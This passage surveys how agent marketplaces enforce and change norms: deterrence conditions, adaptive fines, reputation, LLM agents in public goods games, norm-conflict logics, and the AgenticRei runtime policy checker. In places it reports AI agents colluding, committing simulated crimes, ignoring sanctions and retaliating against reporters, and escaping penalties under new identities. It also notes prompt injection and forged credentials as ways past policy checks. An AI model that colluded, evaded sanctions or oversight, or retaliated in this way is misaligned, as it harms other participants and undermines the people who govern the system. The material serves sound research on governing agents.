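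A successful appeal also has to undo the finding in the software. This is awkward in ANTE because its rules can add facts to the record but not remove them. A market could do what accountants do and add an entry that reverses the mistaken one. The appeal panel's ruling would count as the fact "finding 17 is void", and every norm that attaches a consequence to a finding would have to check for such an entry first. The operator can refund a fine, but it cannot give a wrongly suspended agent back a week of missed auctions, so it would have to compensate the agent's principal or delay the suspension until the appeal deadline passes.

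## How sanctions deter violations

Suppose a seller takes €1,000 for a crate, never sends it, is found at fault, and loses its appeal. The market can make the seller repay the buyer, and it can also punish the seller to discourage others from doing the same. Lopes Cardoso calls compensating the victim *retribution* and discouraging future violations *deterrence*, although "retribution" usually means punishment in everyday English. In ANTE, the contract specifies the retribution, such as a 10% surcharge for late payment, and the institution acts as a go-between. The institution also adds its own deterrence because contracts tend to cover only the most likely breaches, leaving gaps that self-interested agents can exploit.

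### Types of sanction

Sanctions differ in who imposes them and in what the violator loses.

| Imposed by | Money | Access | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution | A fine taken from a deposit | Suspension or expulsion | A public record of violations |
| The victim | A surcharge or compensation | Refusal to trade again | A bad review |
| Other agents | Worse prices for the violator | A boycott | Warnings passed between traders |

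The victim usually knows the most about the breach, but may not punish the violator because it depends on them too heavily. Everyone who joins a boycott loses a trading partner, so each trader would prefer to leave the boycott to the others. The institution has neither problem, but it can only take away what it controls.

Some sanctions also need the violator's cooperation. Lopes Cardoso adopts Fornara and Colombetti's distinction between *active* sanctions, which the violator must carry out, such as paying a surcharge, and *passive* sanctions, which the enforcer may apply to the violator, such as deducting a fine. A seller that ignored its contract can also ignore an active sanction, so a series of active sanctions needs to end with a passive one.

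Institutions can also reward compliance, for example with lower fees, earlier entry to auctions or a better rating. Rewards are expensive when most agents are honest. In a market with 980 honest trades and 20 violations, a €1 reward for each honest trade costs the operator €980, while with fines the operator only has to collect for the 20 violations. Rewards also give agents a reason to fake trades.

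A violator needs a way back to good standing, because an agent permanently excluded from the market has no reason to obey its rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) publish the routes back in a *governance graph*, a machine-readable diagram of an agent's possible standings and the sanctions or repairs that move it between them. A firm can go from active to warned, fined and suspended. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time, and a fined firm can recover its standing through clean conduct or by earning credits. They argue that without such routes, firms would have more reason to hide their violations than to stop.

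Sanctions can also grow with the number of violations an agent commits. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a rule that adds a penalty of $\lambda k$, where $k$ counts an agent's violations and $\lambda$ sets the severity. If $\lambda$ is €50, an agent with one violation faces an extra €50 and an agent with four faces an extra €200. This keeps the penalty small for an honest agent that slips once and makes repeated violations expensive.

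### How large a sanction must be

Let $\Delta\pi$ be the extra profit from a violation, $p$ the chance that the institution imposes a sanction, and $S$ the violator's loss if it does. A violator gains $\Delta\pi$ for certain and expects to lose $pS$, so violating doesn't pay if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply this condition to firms that divide a market between them instead of competing. The condition requires only that the firms respond to profit, not that they care about rules.

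If a violation gains €100 and the chance of a sanction is 0.25, the sanction must be at least €400. The required amount rises quickly as enforcement becomes less likely:

| Chance of a sanction | Smallest sanction that deters a €100 gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | €100 |
| 0.5 | €200 |
| 0.25 | €400 |
| 0.05 | €2,000 |

These fines deter only an agent that has that much to lose. If an agent has €200 in the market and nothing elsewhere that anyone can seize, a €400 fine deters it no more than a €200 fine. The institution can then deter it only by raising $p$ to 0.5. If the agent has less than €100 to lose, even certain detection will not deter it.

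The calculation assumes that agents care only about average profit. A smaller sanction deters a risk-averse agent, which dislikes uncertain losses. In the condition, $p$ is the chance that the whole enforcement process succeeds. If victims report half of all violations and the institution proves half of those reports, $p$ is 0.25.

### Violations that last several rounds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define $\Delta\pi$ as the gain in one round of trading, but $p$ as the chance of enforcement within a monitoring window, which can last longer. A violator that keeps $T$ rounds of gains before the institution acts has more to set against the sanction, so the condition becomes

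$$pS \ge T\,\Delta\pi.$$

If an agent gains €100 a round from a violation and has a 0.25 chance of being sanctioned within five rounds, the sanction must be €2,000 to offset the €500 gain. The one-round formula gives a fine of €400, which has an expected cost of only €100.

Making the violator hand back its gains isn't enough either. It would return the €500 a quarter of the time and keep it otherwise, so it would still profit on average. The institution would have to add a €1,500 fine to the repayment.

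The one-round formula works if the institution has a fresh 0.25 chance of catching the violator in every round. The violator can then expect to last four rounds on average and gain €400, which a €400 sanction cancels. But some violations, such as collusion, show up only as a pattern over several rounds. Suppose a detector needs five rounds of data before it can flag anyone, and then has a 0.25 chance in each later round. A violator that continues until it is flagged expects nine rounds of gains, so the sanction must be €900. A violator that stops after five rounds keeps €500 at no risk, however large the sanction. To deter this strategy, the institution needs a faster detector or a way to investigate past conduct.

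### The cost to honest agents

Monitors sometimes accuse honest agents, which weakens deterrence because agents can be sanctioned even if they follow the rules. Deterrence therefore depends on how much a violation raises the chance of a sanction. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), which studies networks that enforce rules through reputation and the confiscation of deposits, calls this difference the detection gap. It divides the gain from a violation by the gap to get a *deterrence ratio*. If violators have a 25% chance of a sanction and honest agents a 5% chance, the gap is 0.20, and deterring a €100 gain takes a €500 sanction, compared with €400 if honest agents were never sanctioned.

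Each honest agent then expects to lose €25 a round to mistaken sanctions. If honest trading earns €20 a round, honest agents will leave the market.

The framework also defines a global ratio, the highest ratio for any violation in any situation. A market that used one fine for every violation would have to set it at that level. For example, suppose a seller gains €20 by delivering late, with a gap of 0.8, and €100 by selling a buyer's data, with a gap of 0.01. Deterring late delivery requires a fine of €25, and deterring the data sale requires €10,000. A single fine would have to be €10,000 even for late delivery, and few sellers would enter a market with that rule.

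A market's designers may not want to deter every breach. Suppose another customer offers the seller €100 more for the crate, and losing it would cost the original buyer €60. If the seller breaks the contract and pays the buyer €60, the buyer is no worse off and the seller gains €40. A fine of €100 or more would prevent this. Lopes Cardoso cites the economic argument that when every violator is caught, sanctions should equal the harm done, or somewhat less if the parties are risk-averse. The deterrence condition is therefore a better guide for fraud and collusion, which designers want to eliminate, than for ordinary breaches of contract.

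### Fines that adjust themselves

An institution rarely knows in advance how much its agents gain from violations or how much risk they will accept. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira therefore built an adaptive model for ANTE that raises fines when violations are common and lowers them when violations are rare. They tested it in simulations with 10,000 agents and 1,000 time steps.

Each contract in the simulation is a branching series of obligations. Performing an obligation costs the debtor 10 units and gives the creditor 12, and either performing or violating it can lead to a further obligation. Every obligation has its own fine, which starts at zero. The institution detects every violation at no cost and collects every fine, so $p$ is 1.

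The agents differ in two respects. *Risk tolerance*, $r$, determines whether an agent signs a contract, and *social awareness*, $a$, determines whether it performs when violating would pay better. Both range from 0 to just under 1. If $F_{\max}$ is the highest fine that the agent's role in the contract could incur, the rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Sign if} && F_{\max} \le \frac{10r}{1-r}\\
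&\text{Perform if} && \text{gain from violating} \le \frac{10a}{1-a}
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent with a risk tolerance of 0.5 accepts fines of up to 10, while one with 0.2 accepts only 2.5.

After each step, the institution compares the number of violations of each obligation with a limit. The limit is about 10% of all agents when every agent has reached that obligation. When fewer agents have reached it, the limit is lower, but it can be as high as about 25% of those agents. If violations exceed the limit, the institution raises the fine by 0.1. Otherwise, it lowers the fine by only 0.01, to test whether a smaller fine is enough.

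In the experiments with a mixed population, the fines settled at levels that kept violations within the limit. The institution also reduced some fines in ways that nobody had programmed. In one contract, each side had a main duty and a backup duty that applied if it broke the main one. The agents in this experiment planned ahead and expected their partners to be as selfish as themselves. At first they broke their main duties because they expected nothing in return for performing them. Once the fines on the backup duties were high enough, agents gained nothing by breaking a main duty, so each side could rely on the other. Violations of the main duties stopped before step 400, and the fines on them fell to zero.

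It also took higher fines to deter these far-sighted agents than to deter agents who considered only the next obligation or two, and the higher fines led the more cautious agents to sign fewer contracts. With the simpler agents, fines barely affected the number of contracts.

The model failed when most agents were both selfish and cautious, with social awareness and risk tolerance centred on 0.1. Under its formulas, if the last obligation in a contract costs 10 to perform and brings nothing in return, an agent with a social awareness of 0.1 performs it only if the fine is at least 8.9. With a risk tolerance of 0.1, the same agent refuses any contract with a fine above 1.1, so no fine can make it both sign and perform. In the simulation, few of these agents signed contracts, and those that did broke them.

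Heavy fines discourage contracting in the simulation largely because Lopes Cardoso designed the agents to refuse contracts with high fines. They refuse even if they intend to perform, although the institution never punishes an innocent agent. The assumption is still reasonable for real markets, where an honest seller can miss a deadline by accident or be wrongly flagged for a violation. Higher fines may also require larger deposits, which some traders cannot afford. The simulation shows how an institution could search for a fine that balances preventing violations against discouraging trade, but it can't be used to predict how many traders a given fine would drive away from a real market.

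### Reputation and cheap identities

The adaptive model leaves out reputation, although reputation could reduce the need for fines. A bad record lasts longer than a fine and needs no deposit, since other traders punish the violator by going elsewhere or demanding better terms. Fornara and colleagues note that fines are probably the better choice if agents cannot use information about reputation. Agents would be unable to use it if they traded in many markets and each market kept its own records.

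A good reputation can be worth as much as a large deposit. Suppose it earns a seller an extra €20 on each of its next 20 trades. Losing it would cost the seller €400, which is just enough to deter a violation that would gain the seller €100 if the chance of being caught is 0.25.

But the seller can escape this loss by coming back under a new name. If a new identity costs $c$, and the agent has to make $k$ trades without the extra profit $v$ before it has a good record again, its real loss is at most

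$$S_{\text{effective}} = \min(S,\; c + kv).$$

If an agent can take a new identity for a €5 registration fee and rebuild its record in three trades, the €400 loss shrinks to €65. A loss that small cannot deter a €100 violation, even if exposure is certain. Suspension, expulsion and uncollected fines have the same weakness. Penalties that increase with each recorded violation are weakened most, because a new identity resets the count to zero.

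Software makes it easier to escape sanctions by taking a new identity. A person who opens a new shop has to find premises and a new name, whereas a principal can register another copy of the same agent in seconds. Signed messages don't prevent this, because one principal can hold any number of keys. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list "identity fluidity" among the open problems in preventing collusion between AI agents.

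A market can raise the cost of starting again, but honest newcomers bear that cost too. In the example, the registration fee would have to rise from €5 to €340 to restore the €400 loss. The market could instead make newcomers complete 20 trades on poor terms before it treats them as reliable, but this would protect established sellers from competition. A refundable deposit would be cheaper for honest traders, as would tying each agent's record to its principal, if the market could identify the principal.

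Reputation also did comparatively little for cooperation in CoopEval, a test of language models in games where self-interest conflicts with the common good. Contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than reputation or repeated play (cited in Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026, *Guardrails Between Agents*).

### Do language-model agents punish one another?

The deterrence condition assumes an agent that weighs gains against losses. Economists test how people respond to punishment with a *public goods game*, in which each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens and taking a share of what the others put in. If players can pay to punish one another, people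 typically contribute much more, though each player would still rather leave the punishing, and the payment, to somebody else.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing a group each round. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to its group's shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Players in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The researchers compared the results with a 2006 experiment on people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

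| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
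| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The first four models in the table answer directly. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models reason at length before answering, and they contributed less. Most results are averages of five runs, but o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini were run only once each because of the expense.

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, the reverse of what people did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this raises doubts about whether the models understand deterrence. Punishment can also greatly reduce earnings, since each token spent on it destroys four in total. In the o3-mini run with high reasoning, players earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

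The agents' written reasons suggest one explanation. Models whose cooperation collapsed were more likely to cite game theory, including the prediction that a rational player contributes nothing. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Models that cooperated more often wrote about the benefit to the group. This evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT-4o categorized the reasons and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

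The experiment can't show whether sanctions made the agents contribute, because the agents chose their own group. The threat of punishment may have caused Llama's high contributions, or Llama may have been inclined both to contribute and to join the group with sanctions. The model o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, and it identified that this group had no means of enforcing cooperation. This result is more informative for markets, because a market that offers an unregulated alternative may lose the agents it most needs to regulate.

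### Does punishment make them contribute more?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared the same game with and without punishment, but gave players no choice of group. ("Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about the others.) The players were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each. Each token a player put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player in the group. In the version with punishment, a player could assign each of the others up to ten points a round. Each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the player punished.

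| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

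Punishment raised people's contributions by about twelve tokens and slightly lowered those of every model.

Part of the explanation may be that the agents punished the wrong players. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low contributors, which gives players a reason to contribute less. Only the 32B model mainly punished low contributors. People sometimes punish generous players in revenge, but the models showed almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next. Teo warns that the pattern of who was punished was unstable and needs replication.

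The agents also barely responded to what happened during the game. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, whereas the models' stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that a model recognises the type of game, adopts a response that fits it, and keeps to it. If that is right, fining a model would not change how it plays afterwards.

Other explanations are possible. People had much more room to improve, since they were contributing only three tokens by the end without punishment. That can't be the full explanation, because the 32B model could have added twelve tokens and added none. The contribution prompts that Teo prints explain the shared pot but never mention punishment, so agents may have had to infer the threat from lower earnings. Relabelling the punishment as a "fee", a "deduction" or "points" made no consistent difference. Finally, the software counted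 unreadable answers as no punishment, so agents may have punished more than the data show.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a similar result with a wider range of open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The game had the same group size, number of rounds and prices. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish significantly lowered final contributions, by as much as 53% of the tokens a player received. The typical model bought punishment in 97% of its runs. Models that spent more on punishment also had larger falls in contributions, but this correlation doesn't establish which caused the other. Several models contributed almost everything even without punishment, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions.

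Both studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They also tested punishment by peers, which agents could use against the wrong targets or for no reason. An institution can announce its sanctions in advance and apply them only to violators. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that collusion fell when an institution did this in a simulated market. Reasoning models may respond better than others to such sanctions, because an agent that contributes nothing because it has calculated its own profit should also account for a large, likely fine.

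### Agents that do not treat punishment as a loss

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested institutional sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents, all running the same non-reasoning version of Grok. The agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. In one set of runs, nobody enforced the rules. In two other sets, victims and witnesses could report crimes at a police station, and the town immediately sanctioned anyone whose crime it could prove. In one of these, the town proved reported crimes at human rates, and in the other, signed records let it prove every reported crime.

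Across five runs under each condition, the agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement, 267 with human rates of proof and 260 with certain proof. But sanctions were very unlikely because agents rarely reported crimes. In the runs with certain proof, they reported 11 of the 260, so the chance of a sanction was about 4%. At that rate, the deterrence condition would require a sanction of about 2,400 for a gain of 100.

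One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. The other agents committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with human rates of proof and 9 when proof was certain. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with sanctions deterring those agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, a simulation in which agents that expected harsher punishment committed fewer crimes in one-off decisions.

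Anchor did not change. In a later study where agents could report crimes from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, in which each agent takes one turn. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them. The researchers helped design the record-keeping system they were testing, which blocks crimes, so they had an interest in showing that punishment works less well than blocking. They published their plans before each study and released their data.

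Anchor's profile, however, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. The deterrence condition compares a gain with a loss, but a sanction may not be a loss for an agent with these instructions. A larger fine would matter only if the person who wrote the profile had to pay it.

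## How conflicting rules are resolved and rules are changed

A sanction can deter an agent only if the agent has some way to comply. Suppose a marketplace forbids sellers' agents to export customer data. One seller's contract with a customer permits the seller's agent to export that customer's records, and a court then orders the seller to hand them over. The export is now forbidden, permitted and required by different rules. If all three rules stand, the agent breaks one whatever it does, so larger fines can't make it comply.

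### Detecting a conflict

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, give three conditions for a conflict. The two norms must concern overlapping acts, they must apply in overlapping circumstances, and their verdicts must be incompatible. The acts can overlap in three ways:

| Type of conflict | How the acts overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|
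| Direct | They are the same act | "Export the records" and "Do not export the records" |
| Indirect | One is a kind of the other | "Export Ms Roca's records" and "Do not export customer data" |
| Intersecting | Each covers cases that the other doesn't | "Do not export customer data" and "You may send files to your accountant" |

The ban and the court order are in indirect conflict. Whether the contract conflicts with the court order depends on what "may" means. In standard deontic logic, a duty to export implies permission to export, so the contract and the order are compatible. Olson and colleagues instead work with "optional" acts, which are neither required nor forbidden. If "may" means that exporting is optional in this sense, the contract conflicts with the order that requires it.

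Some norms that appear to conflict can both be obeyed. If the court orders the seller to hand over the records and the marketplace forbids sending records by email, the agent can use another channel. But if separate rules ban email, file transfer and every other channel, the court order becomes impossible to obey. Software that compares norms two at a time can miss this conflict, because each ban on its own is compatible with the order.

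Software also has to find the norms before it can compare them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a semi-automatic tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from contracts written in ordinary language and sorts possible conflicts by type, such as a permission that conflicts with a prohibition.

### Rank, recency and specificity

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts between norms by favoring the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later one (*lex posterior*), or the more specific one (*lex specialis*). These principles can give different results for the same conflict.

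| Principle | Ban or contract? | Ban or court order? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The ban, if market rules outrank members' contracts | The court order |
| Recency | The contract, if the parties signed it after the ban | Whichever came later |
| Specificity | The contract, which concerns one customer | The court order, which concerns one customer |

The designer therefore also needs a policy for choosing among the principles. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes a method that works with different policies and determines which norms to keep, modify or remove before the agent starts work, so the agent doesn't have to use resources on legal reasoning while it trades. A court order that arrives after the agent has started would require running the method again.

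Olson and colleagues prove that recency settles the real conflicts between norms in their system, and call specificity a "red herring". In their analysis, a specific norm often seems to override a general one only because the two never conflicted, as with the ban on email. When a general ban and a specific duty do conflict, a later duty creates an exception to the ban, while a later ban cancels the duty.

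Letting the most recent rule win is a reasonable way to interpret one person who keeps changing their mind, which is the situation the calculus models. It wouldn't work for the court order, because the marketplace could cancel the order by reissuing the ban the next morning. Olson and colleagues leave conflicts between institutions to future work. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) applies to agents a taxonomy by the philosopher Hamner Hill, which puts these conflicts in a separate category called normative competition. Recency can settle them only if each institution accepts that the other may overrule it.

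Defeasible rules can express rank directly. Writing $F$, $P$ and $O$ for forbidden, permitted and obligatory, the example becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1:&\quad \text{customer data} \Rightarrow F(\text{export})\\
r_2:&\quad \text{customer data},\ \text{contract} \Rightarrow P(\text{export})\\
r_3:&\quad \text{customer data},\ \text{court order} \Rightarrow O(\text{export})
\end{aligned}
$$

with the priorities $r_2 > r_1$ and $r_3 > r_1$. While the court order stands, the agent must export the records. If a higher court quashes the order, $r_3$ no longer applies and the contract's permission is what remains, without anybody editing a rule. The logic applies the priorities but doesn't supply them. Somebody with authority over the market has to decide that a contract may override the ban.

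### ANTE's hierarchy of contexts

ANTE, an electronic contracting framework, lets contracts override the institution's general norms. In *Norm Defeasibility in an Institutional Normative Framework*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira arrange norms in a tree of *contexts*, with the general norms in the top context. Each contract creates a context below it and inherits the general norms, so the parties only have to write down the terms they want to change. Contract lawyers call such background norms *default rules*.

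In one example, the top context has a default norm for supply agreements. If an agent orders goods at time $t$, the seller must deliver and the buyer must pay, both by $t+2$. A group of companies then signs an agreement that gives one member, Jim, until $t+5$ to deliver any order of more than 99 units. If Tom orders 5 units from Jim at time 1, the default applies and Jim must deliver by time 3. If Tom orders 100 units, the agreement's norm defeats the default and Jim has until time 6. Tom must still pay by time 3, possibly before the goods arrive. Another member, Sam, has negotiated better terms and pays only after delivery.

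Two norms conflict in this model if the same facts trigger both and one norm's context lies inside the other's. The inner norm then replaces everything the outer norm would have required. The clause about Jim's large orders therefore has to repeat the duty to pay, or Tom would get 100 units without owing anything. A drafter who wanted to change only the delivery date could easily forget to repeat it.

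Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira call their principle "lex inferior" because the lower-level norm takes precedence. They want the institution to help agents make contracts, not to impose regulations on them. The principle suits delivery dates, where the parties usually know best, but it would also let the seller's contract override the export ban.

The model can't handle the court order, however. Every norm in it can be overridden, and norms that contracts can't override are left to future work. If the institution entered the order as a norm in the top context, two traders could cancel it by signing a contract. ANTE also looks for conflicts by comparing what triggers the norms, not what they require. If a request for data triggers the ban and a judge's message triggers the duty, the model finds no conflict, and the agent remains bound by both. A market that used ANTE would need mandatory norms,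 as contract law has, and a way to compare what norms require.

### AgenticRei: checking each action before it happens

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply ranked rules to agents based on language models. Their system, AgenticRei, stands between the agent and the outside world, much as a governor does in an electronic institution. It revives Rei, a policy language from the early 2000s, and works in three steps:

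1. *Extract.* When an agent tries to use a tool or send a message to another agent, AgenticRei intercepts the attempt and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "sales agent, export, customer file". It also discards any credential from an issuer that the policy doesn't trust.
2. *Evaluate.* A policy engine outside the language model compares the attempt with the rules. It answers "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny", which it uses when no rule applies or something goes wrong.
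3. *Apply.* The software either carries out the action or returns a message explaining that it would violate the policy.

The language model has no part in the decision, so if a malicious web page tricks it into attempting a forbidden export, the export still doesn't happen.

Rules can also refer to categories. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once somebody records that such results are a type of health information. The engine works out these relationships when it loads the rules, which makes each later decision fast. In preliminary measurements on one computer, a full decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The engine's query took less than 1 millisecond, and communication between programs took the rest.

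Besides allowing or denying actions, AgenticRei can attach an *obligation* to a permission. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei registers the obligation with a deadline before it returns the result of the installation, and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. A *dispensation* releases an agent from an obligation. For example, an agent that makes a large payment must normally report it to the US Treasury within 15 days, but need not if the recipient belongs to an exempt category.

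*Priority rules* settle conflicts between named rules. For example, one organisation's policy forbids the export of regulated data, another rule permits it for an agent with a credential from a particular compliance authority, and a priority rule puts the permission first. A marketplace could handle the court order this way by having the authority check the order and issue the credential. The engine would then allow the export, but it would not make the agent carry it out. AgenticRei responds only to what agents attempt, so an agent that ignored the court would not trigger a check.

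The payment example also shows how hard such policies are to write. As printed, it doesn't permit ordinary payments, so under default deny the agent couldn't make any. The permission for approved payments doesn't mention size, so even a small payment with the treasury's approval would create a duty to report it. The example is only an illustration, and its authors agree that policy writing needs experts in both governance and logic. They add that Rei has no tool for checking a set of rules for conflicts before it goes into use.

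AgenticRei is a prototype. It checks whether a credential names a trusted issuer but doesn't verify the cryptographic signature, so an agent could forge a credential. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the Agent2Agent protocol and to Microsoft's framework for building agents. They haven't settled what evidence would prove that an agent has fulfilled an obligation. Their paper supports its case with worked policies but reports no trials with agents doing real tasks.

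### Can common policy languages do the same?

Joshi and colleagues argue that the policy languages companies already use mostly can't express these rules. They name XACML, an older access control standard; Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine; and Cedar, which Amazon developed. Their own review of related work weakens the claim. XACML has algorithms for combining conflicting rules, and it has obligations, although it treats them as instructions to the enforcing software and doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them. ODRL, a web standard for digital rights, has duties but doesn't specify how to enforce them.

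The export example can be handled correctly without a priority rule. In Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, but an author can write the exception into the prohibition by forbidding export unless the agent has the compliance authority's credential. Rego can return structured data as well as yes or no, so a policy can return both a permission and a requirement to notify the head of security. Another program would have to track the deadline, as a separate component does in AgenticRei.

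AgenticRei mainly adds organisation. A priority rule has a name and appears in the audit record, and the policy can specify who may change it. An exception written inside a prohibition is harder to find when a customer asks why their data left the company. The better organisation is an advantage in a market with several rule-makers, but it isn't a difference in what the languages can express. Nobody has yet compared how many mistakes people make when they write the same policy in Rei and in Cedar.

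### Who may change a rule

Adding a priority or an exception changes the rules, so a market needs rules for making rules. Olivieri (2022) calls these meta-rules, and includes among them norms that give someone the power to make other norms.

King treats rules for changing rules as a type of constitutive norm, in which a vote counts as enacting a change. The distinction between power and permission therefore applies to rule-makers: a law made without the required procedure is void, whereas one that infringes a human right is valid but violates a higher norm. King's model of the second case places the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights above its directive on retaining communications data, and the directive above a set of national regulations. If the lower rules don't comply, the software searches for the smallest set of additions, deletions and modifications that would make them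 comply, to stay close to what their designers intended.

Judging whether a rule change is valid can be difficult, because the new rule may alter the facts that determine its own validity. Suppose a market's members vote that only traders with a deposit count as members, and backdate the rule to last month. If half the voters had no deposit, it is unclear whether the vote was valid.

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) gives a full procedure for changing rules while a system runs. The agents share a resource, such as a processor, and a chair decides who uses it next. Designers fix most of the rules and leave three open to amendment. The rule for choosing the next user has four versions, the limit on consecutive turns has three, and the rule on permitted uses has two, which gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible rulebooks. Three of these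 are inconsistent, and no agent has the power to propose them.

Any other member can propose a different rulebook. If another member seconds the proposal and nobody objects, it takes effect at once. If somebody objects, the members debate it and vote, though members under sanction cannot vote. Members can change the majority required for such votes in the same way, through a vote at a higher level. The rules of the highest level are fixed.

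Artikis adds two limits on proposals to change the rules. A proposal must not be too far from the current rulebook, measured as a distance between the two sets of choices, and it must be good for the system as a whole, for example by keeping the average wait short. Anyone who proposes a change outside these limits commits a violation.

### How two members captured the rules

Artikis tests the procedure on a scripted run with a chair and six members. The allocation rule is first come, first served. Members 3 and 5 are behind two others in the queue and want the chair to choose at random instead, which would improve their chances. Changing the allocation rule requires a 75% majority, so they start by changing the size of the majority required.

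| Proposal | Majority required | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide allocation rules by simple majority | 75% | 5 | 1 | Carried |
| Choose the next user at random | Simple majority | 3 | 2 | Carried |

The second proposal was forbidden because it would make the system work worse. Member 5 made it anyway, was sanctioned, and lost the right to vote on it. The proposal still passed with 60% of the votes, though it would have failed under the old rule even if member 5 had voted. The chair then gave member 3 the next turn.

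The votes are scripted, so the run doesn't show how real agents would vote, but it does show a weakness in the design. The limits on harmful proposals affect only *permission*, so a forbidden proposal is still valid and its author is only penalized. Member 5's side gained more from the new rule than it lost from one missing vote. If the limits applied to the *power* to propose, as they do for the three inconsistent rulebooks, the proposal would have had no effect. However, it is harder to calculate whether a change is good for everyone than whether a rulebook is consistent, and whoever did the calculation would have a veto.

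Cheap identities make capture even easier. Suppose two members of a six-member market want a change and the other four oppose it. If each new identity costs €5 and carries a vote, the two can win a simple majority by registering three more agents, for €15. Requiring a 75% majority would only raise this to ten agents, for €50. Tying votes to verified principals would prevent this. Weighting votes by deposit or trading record would make it more expensive, but would give control of the rules to the richest or most established traders.

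Excluding members from the vote is also risky. Fornara and colleagues mention later work by Jeremy Pitt and others that builds agent institutions on Elinor Ostrom's ideas. Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and water, and found that the lasting ones usually let most of the people bound by the rules take part in changing them. In such *self-organising* institutions, a rule that removes the votes of sanctioned members gives the majority a reason to sanction its opponents.

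### What happens to duties already incurred

Suppose a buyer misses the deadline for a €1,000 payment and owes a 10% surcharge. The next day, the market cuts the surcharge to 5%. The buyer might still owe €100, because the 10% rate applied when the payment was late. It might owe €50 if the new rule applies to past events. If repealing the old rule cancels all its effects and the new one covers only future delays, the buyer owes no surcharge.

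Software will produce one of these answers even if nobody has chosen it. Artikis notes that a procedure can specify whether the earlier effects of a repealed rule survive, and cites logics by Governatori and colleagues that can represent both outcomes. Keeping the €100 is the safest choice for a market. If changes applied to past events, buyers who owed surcharges would have a reason to vote to lower them, and sellers would have a reason to raise them.

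Changing a default rule can also change existing contracts that rely on it. If an operator using ANTE changed the default delivery time from two days to four, later orders under every agreement that did not specify a delivery time would follow the new default. A buyer who had accepted two days would have to accept four, unless the institution applied the defaults in force when the parties signed.

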